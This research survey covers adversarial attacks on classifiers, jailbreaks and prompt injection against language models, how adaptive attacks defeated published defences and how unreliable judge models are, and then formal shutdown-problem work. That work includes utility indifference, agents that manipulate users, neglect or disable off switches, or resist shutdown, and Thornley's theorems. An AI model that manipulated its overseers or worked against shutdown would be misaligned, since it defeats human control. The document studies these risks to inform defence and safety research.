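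Attackers are also likely to rely on guesswork because many published attacks require either a copy of the model or a large number of queries, and attackers of a deployed system may have neither. Facebook's spam detector, for instance, had four layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques. The top layers blocked attacks that rely on large numbers of requests, and deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. The system also didn't respond immediately, so a spammer might not know which action had triggered it, or even that a model was involved.

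The number of queries is also a poor measure of the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might prefer the quicker method, but researchers seldom measure how long an attack takes to prepare. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

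Lists of real-world attacks can make the threat look more established than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

More recent incident data haven't overturned the finding, but they are only a weak test of it. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and a search from 2022 can't cover the later ones. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a larger collection of 7,714 incidents involving language models. Of the 6,639 that the researchers could label, 6,297 were security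 incidents such as software exploits and data leaks. Those entries came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which are unlikely to include reports of someone quietly fooling a classifier.

AI agents may reduce the effort an attack takes. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who used about a dozen of them to write malware, test it against commercial security software and revise it. The agents reported almost complete success in their notes. The evidence didn't fully support this, but the agents did shorten weeks of work to days. Sophos sees this as a faster version of familiar attacks. If agents also make expertise in machine learning easy to obtain, the argument that criminals won't bother with elaborate attacks will become weaker.

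Defending a classifier against small-perturbation attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so it matters how often those attacks occur. In a separate section of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow argues that designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to the conditions they expect in use. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *a* points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points, and all errors count equally. The defence reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of all inputs.

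The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gained at most 45.8 on attacked ones, so at least 15% of its inputs would have to be attacks for overall accuracy to improve. For MeanSparse, compared with the best conventional network, the threshold is at least 7%. These thresholds would be lower where a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake, but nothing in the field evidence suggests that small-perturbation attacks are nearly this common.

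### Reasons to keep studying the norm bound

Carlini and colleagues' claim that robustness to small changes is a necessary condition is most convincing for an attacker like the pirate, who controls every pixel of the video. It is less convincing for someone with a sticker, who can't set each pixel in a car's camera image. In network security, the inputs are traffic measurements that depend heavily on one another, so an attacker can't alter them freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives this and attackers' lack of access to the model as reasons why gradient attacks are impractical there.

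In the invariance experiments, changes within a bound of 0.4 could turn one digit into another. A perfect classifier would change its answer when the digit changed, and so would fail the formal test at that bound. Robustness is therefore necessary only at bounds too small to change the image's content. Researchers also cannot enlarge a small bound until it covers realistic attacks. Any bound wide enough to include the background changes that defeated the network of Mądry and colleagues would also include pictures of other digits.

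So the necessary-condition defence holds for small bounds and for attackers with precise control over the input, but it doesn't show that this condition should come first. Gilmer and colleagues propose another necessary condition, that a classifier withstand simple random changes that preserve the content, such as the lines across the digits. Any classifier that resists a skilled attacker who can make such changes must also resist an unskilled one, and unskilled attackers are easier to simulate.

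The bound on perturbation size is easier to defend as a way to study neural networks. People have labelled only a tiny fraction of all possible images. If a small enough change never alters what a picture shows, researchers can give every image close to a labelled one the same label, and so test a network on images that nobody has looked at. Carlini writes in his slides that he doesn't care whether a defence is robust as long as "we learn something new".

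Tramèr and colleagues learned something new by taking the bound seriously. They asked how a network that ignores real changes could still score well on the ordinary test, and concluded that MNIST contains clues that predict the label without defining the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels presumably has little to do with whether a shape is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well, even when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. This kind of result justifies the research even if no attacker ever uses small perturbations, but it doesn't justify a paper that raises robust accuracy by a few points, explains nothing about networks and gives security as its motive.

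Work on the norm bound also improved how researchers test defences. Adaptive attacks and checks for hardness inversion are useful wherever a weak test could mislead a defender, whatever the real attacker can change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient-guided search to find weaknesses in a detector in commercial use. It concedes that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best. The gradient search can still be a good test because it finds the vulnerable parts of a file more efficiently.

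Gilmer and colleagues object that the norm-bounded problem created some of the difficulty that these methods address. Since exact checks take too long for most networks, they expected researchers to keep publishing scores that others would later overturn. They would rather developers used whole families of content-preserving changes only in the final test, never in training. Such a test is easier to run honestly and closer to what unskilled attackers do. But as they acknowledge, it can miss weaknesses that an intelligent attacker would find, so a defender who expects such an attacker still needs to test with adaptive attacks.

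## Attacks on language models, where no perturbation bound applies

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of an attacker who needed to change a picture invisibly, but it is easier to find people who want harmful help from a language model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, states that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop ways to break into computer systems. It gives no details, so these cases don't show that anyone needed a sophisticated attack on a model.

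Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past these safeguards. In a related attack called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page, to make the model act against that user.

### Why the old definition doesn't fit

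Schwinn and colleagues write the general robustness problem as

δ*(*x*) = max over *x′* in *C*(*x*) of *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)),

where *x* is the original input, *C*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, *f* is the model and *d* measures how much the output changed. For an image classifier, *C*(*x*) contains every picture within the norm bound, and *d* is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a jailbreak, neither *C* nor *d* has an obvious definition.

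*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains what is wrong with *C*. The correct label for an image depends on what it shows, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the label "dog" has achieved nothing. The rules therefore have to keep the attacker close to the original image. But a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the user typed, so there is no original to stay close to and any text could be an attack.

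Researchers could still invent a limit, such as one on how many words an attacker may add to a fixed request. The limit would make results easier to compare, but real attackers would have no reason to obey it.

Some attackers can also alter the model itself. This would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain one can make it inaccurate. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from a language model can retrain it to give that answer and needn't care if it gets worse at everything else.

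Removing the perturbation bound also leaves no agreed standard for separating real attacks from trivial cases, as Rando and colleagues point out. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

The output measure *d* is no easier to define. Early studies searched the model's answer for fixed phrases, which is a crude test of harm. People also disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

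A precise definition would not be enough either. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of defining a bad answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule without error, but it would have nothing to do with safety. They distinguish the criterion researchers care about, *s*, from the judge used to apply it, *J*. An *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that *J* counts as successful. It can mislead because *J* misapplies *s*, or because *s* is a poor definition of harm.

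### Language models as judges

Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers usually have another language model decide which ones are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Schwinn co-wrote, checked how well this works. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of another's.

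The sample left out every answer the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals, so these judges would probably do better on a full set of answers. But the flagged answers are the ones that count toward a success rate. The human labels are also limited, because they recorded whether the model was willing to help but not whether its instructions would work.

Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of a hundred harmless answers 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. An attack that produces many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one selects partly for the judge's mistakes,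 which is another case of Goodhart's law. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

Judge models can also make a model look safer than it is. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

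### Two proposals for making progress

In a paper first posted in 2025, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr note that even the norm-bounded image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that the problems that followed it are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They use jailbreaks to illustrate all three difficulties. Even the definition of unlearning, which was once exact, became vague when researchers began trying to remove whole topics.

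Jailbreaks are harder to solve than adversarial images, partly because attacks are harder to search for. With images, a program that follows the gradient finds damaging changes better than any person can. Text consists of separate words, so a program can't adjust it by tiny amounts, and there is no formula for harm that it could maximize. People still find the best attacks by hand. Defenders also lack the proofs of robustness they had for images, because methods such as randomized smoothing only cover changes within a certain radius of the original input, and nobody has a meaningful radius for a jailbreak.

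Researchers have to measure how helpful a model remains as well as how harmful its answers are, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. And a defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses.

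Schwinn and colleagues make much the same diagnosis but emphasize the remedy more. They want researchers to split the problem into measurable parts. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could check for success by comparing the output with the key. This would test how well an attack algorithm searches without requiring anyone to define harm. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly on open models, which stay the same between experiments, and to compare results on shared leaderboards.

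They accept that narrow tests could draw attention away from real threats. A deployed chatbot has filters and monitoring that a test on a bare model leaves out. People have also found simple weaknesses by hand that automated attacks missed.

The two groups would count slightly different things as progress. Schwinn and colleagues would count a result on a narrow problem if others can reproduce it and compare it with their own. Rando and colleagues would first ask what a paper is for. They think a security paper can be valuable for showing a clear and immediate danger, even when nobody can quantify the harm. For papers aimed at scientific understanding, they too recommend formal sub-problems. They are wary of claims that newer models are safer, because defences may have improved against typical attacks while barely improving against the worst ones.

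So the positions hardly conflict, and Schwinn and colleagues describe the two papers as complementary. On both views, researchers should keep using the exact problem for science but stop presenting it as a model of the real threat. Olsson drew a similar distinction in 2019.

Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving the broader one. This argument is less convincing, because the broader problem sometimes allows solutions that the limited ones rule out. For example, a filter can check a chatbot's text before the user sees it, but it has almost nothing to check when an image classifier returns only a label. Schwinn and colleagues mention this as a new opportunity for defenders.

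*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of an exact objective. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations, adapting to the defender over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary software to check the model's output, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. A leaked secret is easy to recognize, which makes the result unusually clear and is probably also why the defence worked. Nobody knows how to write a similar check that catches all dangerous chemistry advice.

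### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) was the largest demonstration that weak tests had misled defenders. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used far more computation than the original tests, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

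| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, every case for the other two |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

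A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one of the trained defences, but the adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so the results aren't due to a judge counting failed attacks as successes. They followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the percentages aren't comparable across defences.

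The percentages also don't show how much protection a defence gives against an ordinary criminal, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that adding one such filter, a guard model, cut the success rate of its main attack from 74% against an unprotected model to 3%. Most of the other safeguards made no clear difference.

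Some evaluators therefore measure how much effort an attack takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute said it had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests for every system it had tested. But experts needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one system, and over 7 hours in another released six months later. The institute found much less progress on other kinds of misuse, and on models whose weights are public.

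FAR.AI measured an attacker's effort in money by estimating the cost of using its automated toolkit to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given area. For the weakest of four leading models, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. For the two strongest, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures are closer to what a criminal cares about than a distance in pixel values is. Apruzzese and colleagues had complained that papers on attacks seldom reported costs.

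A dollar figure depends on which attacks the testers use, however. FAR.AI withheld some attacks from its tests and warns that skilled people could find many more that work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a UK AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the then-newest version of ChatGPT. The cost measure also doesn't define harm, so somebody still has to decide which answers count as successes.

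### What carried over from the image problem

Solving the norm-bounded problem would not have stopped jailbreaks, but researchers working on it developed useful methods. The most important were the adaptive attack and the rule that surviving a test doesn't prove a defence robust. Nasr and colleagues apply both to language models.

Two more specific lessons from image classifiers also held for language models. The three language-model defences in the table that relied on training failed much as Mądry and colleagues' network had when trained against a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues fooled language models and their filters together, as attackers had fooled image classifiers and their detectors.

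Nasr and colleagues found that most papers on language-model defences tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. They judged this worse than the testing done in image research a decade earlier. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many image defences, worked on the study.

The automated tools carried over less well. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and got better results from other kinds of search. In a competition they ran with more than 500 people, participants collectively broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. A fixed set of attacks like the one RobustBench runs would therefore miss many vulnerabilities. A thorough test of a language model still needs skilled people, which makes it expensive and hard to repeat.

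One of the old checks on a test's quality also doesn't work for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so if a defence survives that attacker, the test must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the input, so when a model survives one, researchers can't tell from the result alone whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

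## Utility indifference as a definition of accepting shutdown

In the earlier cases the attackers were people, but with shutdown the worry is that the AI system itself will work against its operators. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why this requires no survival instinct. It considers an agent that maximizes the expected value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. If that number is how many paperclips exist, the agent has a reason to stay on, because it expects fewer paperclips if it is shut down. Almost any other goal gives it a similar reason. A capable enough agent might disable its off switch, talk its programmers out of using it, or build a second agent that has no switch.

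Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs more premises. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal without helping on balance, and a catastrophe would set back many of them. The argument therefore depends on which goals an agent has and how it weighs them.

The formal problem leaves that dispute open. It assumes that the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because its programmers wrote down a goal that may be wrong. The task is to change the utility function so that the agent no longer has that reason.

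### Five requirements for a shutdown button

In broad terms, Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to let its programmers alter it or turn it off, never try to deceive or manipulate them, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve their control as it builds new systems. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they ask for a utility function that does the following:

1. It makes the agent shut down when somebody presses the button.
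2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It makes the agent build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it leaves the agent pursuing its normal goal.

The third requirement matters because, if shutdown were very rewarding, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

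An obvious approach is to give the agent a normal utility function that applies unless somebody presses the button, and another that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The agent then tries to bring about whichever case is worth more. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory until the public presses a button to end the production of petrol cars. Each petrol car earns 2 points before the press. When each electric car earned 1.5 points after the press, the agent diverted some production into lobbying for a later press, and when each earned 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the seven values tested, only 2 points resulted in no lobbying. Programmers can't expect to find such an exact balance in advance for an agent whose prospects keep changing.

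### Armstrong's correction term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed letting the agent calculate the balance. In its example, a guard with a finger on a detonator watches an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Normally the AI would take control of the explosives before misbehaving. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with misbehaving, its simplest plan would be to leave the explosives alone, and the guard could still detonate them.

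In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes a first action *a*₁, makes an observation *o* that tells it whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action *a*₂. Its utility function *U* is

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if nobody has pressed the button,

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody has.

*U*ₙ is the normal utility function, *U*ₛ is the one that rewards shutting down, and *f* is the correction:

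*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

The first term is the agent's expected normal utility after action *a*₁ if nobody presses the button. The second is its expected shutdown utility after the same action if somebody does.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 1. The correction adds 10 − 1 = 9 after a press, so the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Now suppose the button has an even chance of being pressed unless the agent jams it, and the agent would lose 0.1 by jamming it. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and jamming it is worth 9.9, so the agent jams it. With the correction, leaving it alone is worth 10 and jamming it is still worth 9.9, so the agent leaves it alone.

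The agent also still obeys after a press, because the correction is then a fixed amount that it receives whatever it does next. Its best second action is therefore whichever one scores highest under *U*ₛ. Soares and colleagues prove this, and also that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

That second result also causes the problem. Suppose a cable connects the button to machines that the agent controls, and the agent can keep the button working by giving up 0.1 utility. If the cable fails, the agent will still learn of a press but the machines will keep running, and that outcome has a utility of −100 under *U*ₛ.

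| | Value if nobody presses | *U*ₛ if somebody presses | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays 0.1 to maintain the cable | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Agent lets the cable fail | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent lets the cable fail because 10 is more than 9.9. Neglecting the cable makes shutdown 101 points worse, but the correction grows by 101.1, which more than offsets the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the maintenance would reduce the agent's utility and however bad the failed shutdown would be.

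The same reasoning applies to anything the agent builds. Their example is an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. If making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that preserving indifference in a self-improving AI would take great care. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an agent might find another use for the button's parts, and shows that under a simple version of indifference, even a slight benefit can be enough reason to dismantle the button.

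Soares and colleagues trace this failure to a conflict between their own requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a normal one until somebody presses the button can't also spend effort preparing for shutdown. Somebody has to decide how much effort is right, and asking for as much as possible would be a mistake, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

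A different failure comes from how the agent handles probabilities. With the correction, an action's total value is E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁], so before the observation the agent acts exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a later proof by Armstrong that indifference and this kind of ignorance are, in a certain sense, equivalent.

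Soares and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It values this plan by what happens if the button isn't pressed, in which case the coin must have landed heads. The plan is therefore worth 10, and the agent builds the arm. The agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely, but it will arrange for presses to coincide with bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after every bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button for it.

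### What indifference provably removes

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare indifference with other proposals in a single mathematical framework. They credit it with one established success: an indifferent agent has no incentive to control the shutdown instruction as a means to its goal. They then ask what else must be true for the human to be safe, and give three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent, along with any agents it has built, shuts down whenever the human asks.
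- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. This rules out an agent that escapes shutdown by making itself indispensable.

If all three hold, the human's expected utility is provably no lower than neutral. Utility indifference guarantees only a weaker version, in which the agent obeys every instruction that has a chance of arising, and even this takes four assumptions. The first is that the human stays vigilant while the agent pursues its normal goal as if no shutdown were coming. The second is that this behavior also leaves shutdown possible, including for any agents built along the way. The third is that both instructions always have some chance of being given, and the fourth is that caution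 holds whatever the agent does. The first two assumptions take for granted much of what an operator would have wanted the method to ensure.

Carey and Everitt give an example where the vigilance assumption fails. A user is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running, and gives the right instruction unless the agent manipulates them. If manipulation serves the agent's normal goal, an indifferent agent manipulates the user and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The user sometimes fails to request a shutdown they need, and their average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down immediately. The agent manipulates the user to serve its normal goal rather than to avoid shutdown, and it has no reason to care that the instruction is now badly informed.

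*Causal indifference*, a later method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes some of these problems. The agent evaluates each plan twice, once supposing that an outside intervention has set the instruction to "continue" and once to "shut down", and adds the results. In the cable example, maintenance is now worth 9.9 + 1 = 10.9 and neglect is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent maintains the cable. It also avoids building agents that would ignore the button. The agent no longer favors the arm either, because supposing that an outside intervention has kept the button unpressed gives the agent no information about the coin.

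Under causal indifference, the agent still fails to keep the user informed, and in the manipulation example it picks the same policy as before. The agent also ignores real correlations between the button and other events. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, suggests that this might lead the agent to treat the actual world as extremely unlikely and therefore misbehave.

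Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that requires the agent to be obedient, vigilant and cautious while it pursues its goal. It provably works if any suitable policy exists. But vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human. Programmers who could specify that could make it the agent's goal, and would then have much less need for a shutdown button. The proposal is useful mainly as a precise target for methods that approximate these two conditions, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans.

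### Indifference conflicts with sensible betting

One might hope that a cleverer correction term would avoid all these problems. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* limits that hope by showing that two attractive conditions are incompatible:

- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it. This stops the agent paying to influence the button.
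- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

The original example involves bets on a war, but a reader restated it in a comment as an example about shutdown. The agent can look dangerous, which makes the shutdown button 90% likely to be pressed, or look safe, which makes it 10% likely. It can also bet on continuing, by starting long projects, or on shutdown, by doing work that is easy to interrupt. Two of the four combinations carry a fee of 0.1.

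| Action | Utility if nobody presses | Utility if somebody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look dangerous, bet on continuing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| B: look dangerous, bet on shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| C: look safe, bet on shutdown | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| D: look safe, bet on continuing | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

The button is equally likely to be pressed under A and B, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer B to A. For the same reason, it must prefer D to C. But C is better than B whether or not the button is pressed, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer C to B, and likewise A to D. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to D, D to C, C to B, and B to A. A similar example exists for any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally.

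The agent that Soares and colleagues analysed no longer bets sensibly. It accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, no matter how likely a press is.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way, and doesn't conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Sane betting may also be less desirable than it sounds. The commenter who translated the example describes an AI that can boost human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. If both plans make it almost impossible that anyone will press the button, sane betting favours the virus whenever it scores higher, even though the virus prevents a press only by changing the people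 who would make it.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that don't depend on any particular correction term. The first, which Thorstad restates, is about an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying costs nothing. The theorem has six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
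- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would do at the next step.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

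Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. It keeps the premises about available options and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two results the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Suppose an agent likes to discover facts and could discover zero to five in either a short or a long run. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Since the agent prefers more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, it can rank the two runs equally in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more pairs, it has a reason to influence the button.

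The third theorem is about what an agent will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. It adds one premise to those of the second, that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. Suppose the agent would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and doesn't mind whether an idle step comes before shutdown. Then it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and an agent needs patience to carry out long projects.

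Rejecting any one of the premises could avoid the conclusion. Utility indifference violates the premise about available options, because its correction depends on what else the agent could have achieved, so the same shutdown is worth more when the alternatives are better. Other researchers reject completeness, as in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

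Thorstad considers preferences that depend on a request. His dog would rather eat something foul it has found, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to continue but prefer to stop when asked. Some versions of this idea reject the premise that the agent doesn't care about tampering. Preferences that depend on a request explain obedience well, but a dog that drops things when asked may still learn to eat them out of sight. An agent also needs a reason not to influence whether the request comes.

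### Whether indifference treats only a symptom

A commenter on Arbital's article questions the whole approach. They had understood corrigibility as something that should follow from intellectual humility, and they object that indifference doesn't address humility, however well it works. Indifference removes one symptom of an agent's misplaced confidence in its own goal.

Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent whose behaviour corresponds to "understanding that it might be flawed", but they were far from able to formalize this, so they thought it wiser to begin by removing bad incentives. An agent that took its own fallibility seriously would have a reason to maintain the cable, because it might need stopping, and to keep its user informed, because the user might notice its mistake. Indifference provides neither reason, and an indifferent agent learns nothing about its goal when someone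 presses the shutdown button. The off-switch game, a later model, is an attempt to derive deference from an agent's uncertainty about what people want.

Soares and colleagues defend the formal problem as a small model for studying the incentives. They emphasize that they never expected anyone to attach such a button to a real machine. Arbital calls the switch a "crisp subproblem" of both corrigibility and value learning, the task of teaching an AI what people want. In both, an agent has to change its goal in response to something it observes, without gaining a reason to tamper with the observation. A solution for one button might therefore carry over to other kinds of correction.

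Later work gives the defence some support. Researchers could prove within the model that indifference fails to protect the button, and causal indifference then dealt with that failure. The manipulation example showed that removing an agent's wish to influence an instruction doesn't ensure that the instruction is good. Here the exact statement helped researchers find what it had omitted, whereas research on norm-bounded images mostly raised a score.

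People can still easily mistake a solution to the small problem for a solution to the large one. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proved that certain learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruption, which, according to Arbital, the media misreported as a general off switch for AI. One of those algorithms, Q-learning, values each situation as if the agent will always take the best next action, so it can't represent an interruption and never learns to avoid one. A system that understood its own circumstances would probably not have this limitation.

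The formula also takes *U*ₛ as given, although defining a safe shutdown is hard. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent partway through constructing a building should stop its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take the structure down first, which might keep parts of the agent running for days.

Holtman claims to have met all five requirements for the button, including the one about successors. His proof uses a general mathematical model and covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes. He warns that in hostile ones, some force may be strong enough to break the safety features. He also reports that his follow-up work found an agent that provably meets the five requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like. Carey and Everitt later state that no algorithm yet satisfies all the criteria of Soares and colleagues, but they mean the four broad criteria,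 which forbid deceiving or manipulating the programmers about anything. Both claims can be true, since an agent could satisfy every requirement about its button and still deceive its programmers about something else.

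## The off-switch game and its assumptions

An indifferent agent lets people switch it off because a correction term makes up for whatever it loses. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent a better reason. Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular human but isn't certain what that is. If the human switches it off, the robot treats this as evidence that its plan was bad.

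### Why an uncertain robot waits

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room. The action is worth *U* to the human, and *U* is negative if the human would be better off without it. The human knows *U* but can't write their preferences into a program. The robot knows only how likely each value of *U* is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. The result is worth *U*.
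- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The result is worth *U* if the human lets it continue and 0 if the human switches it off.

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that they allow the action when *U* is positive and switch the robot off when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever *U* turns out to be, the larger of the two is at least *U* and at least 0, so the same holds on average:

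E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ E[*U*] and E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ 0.

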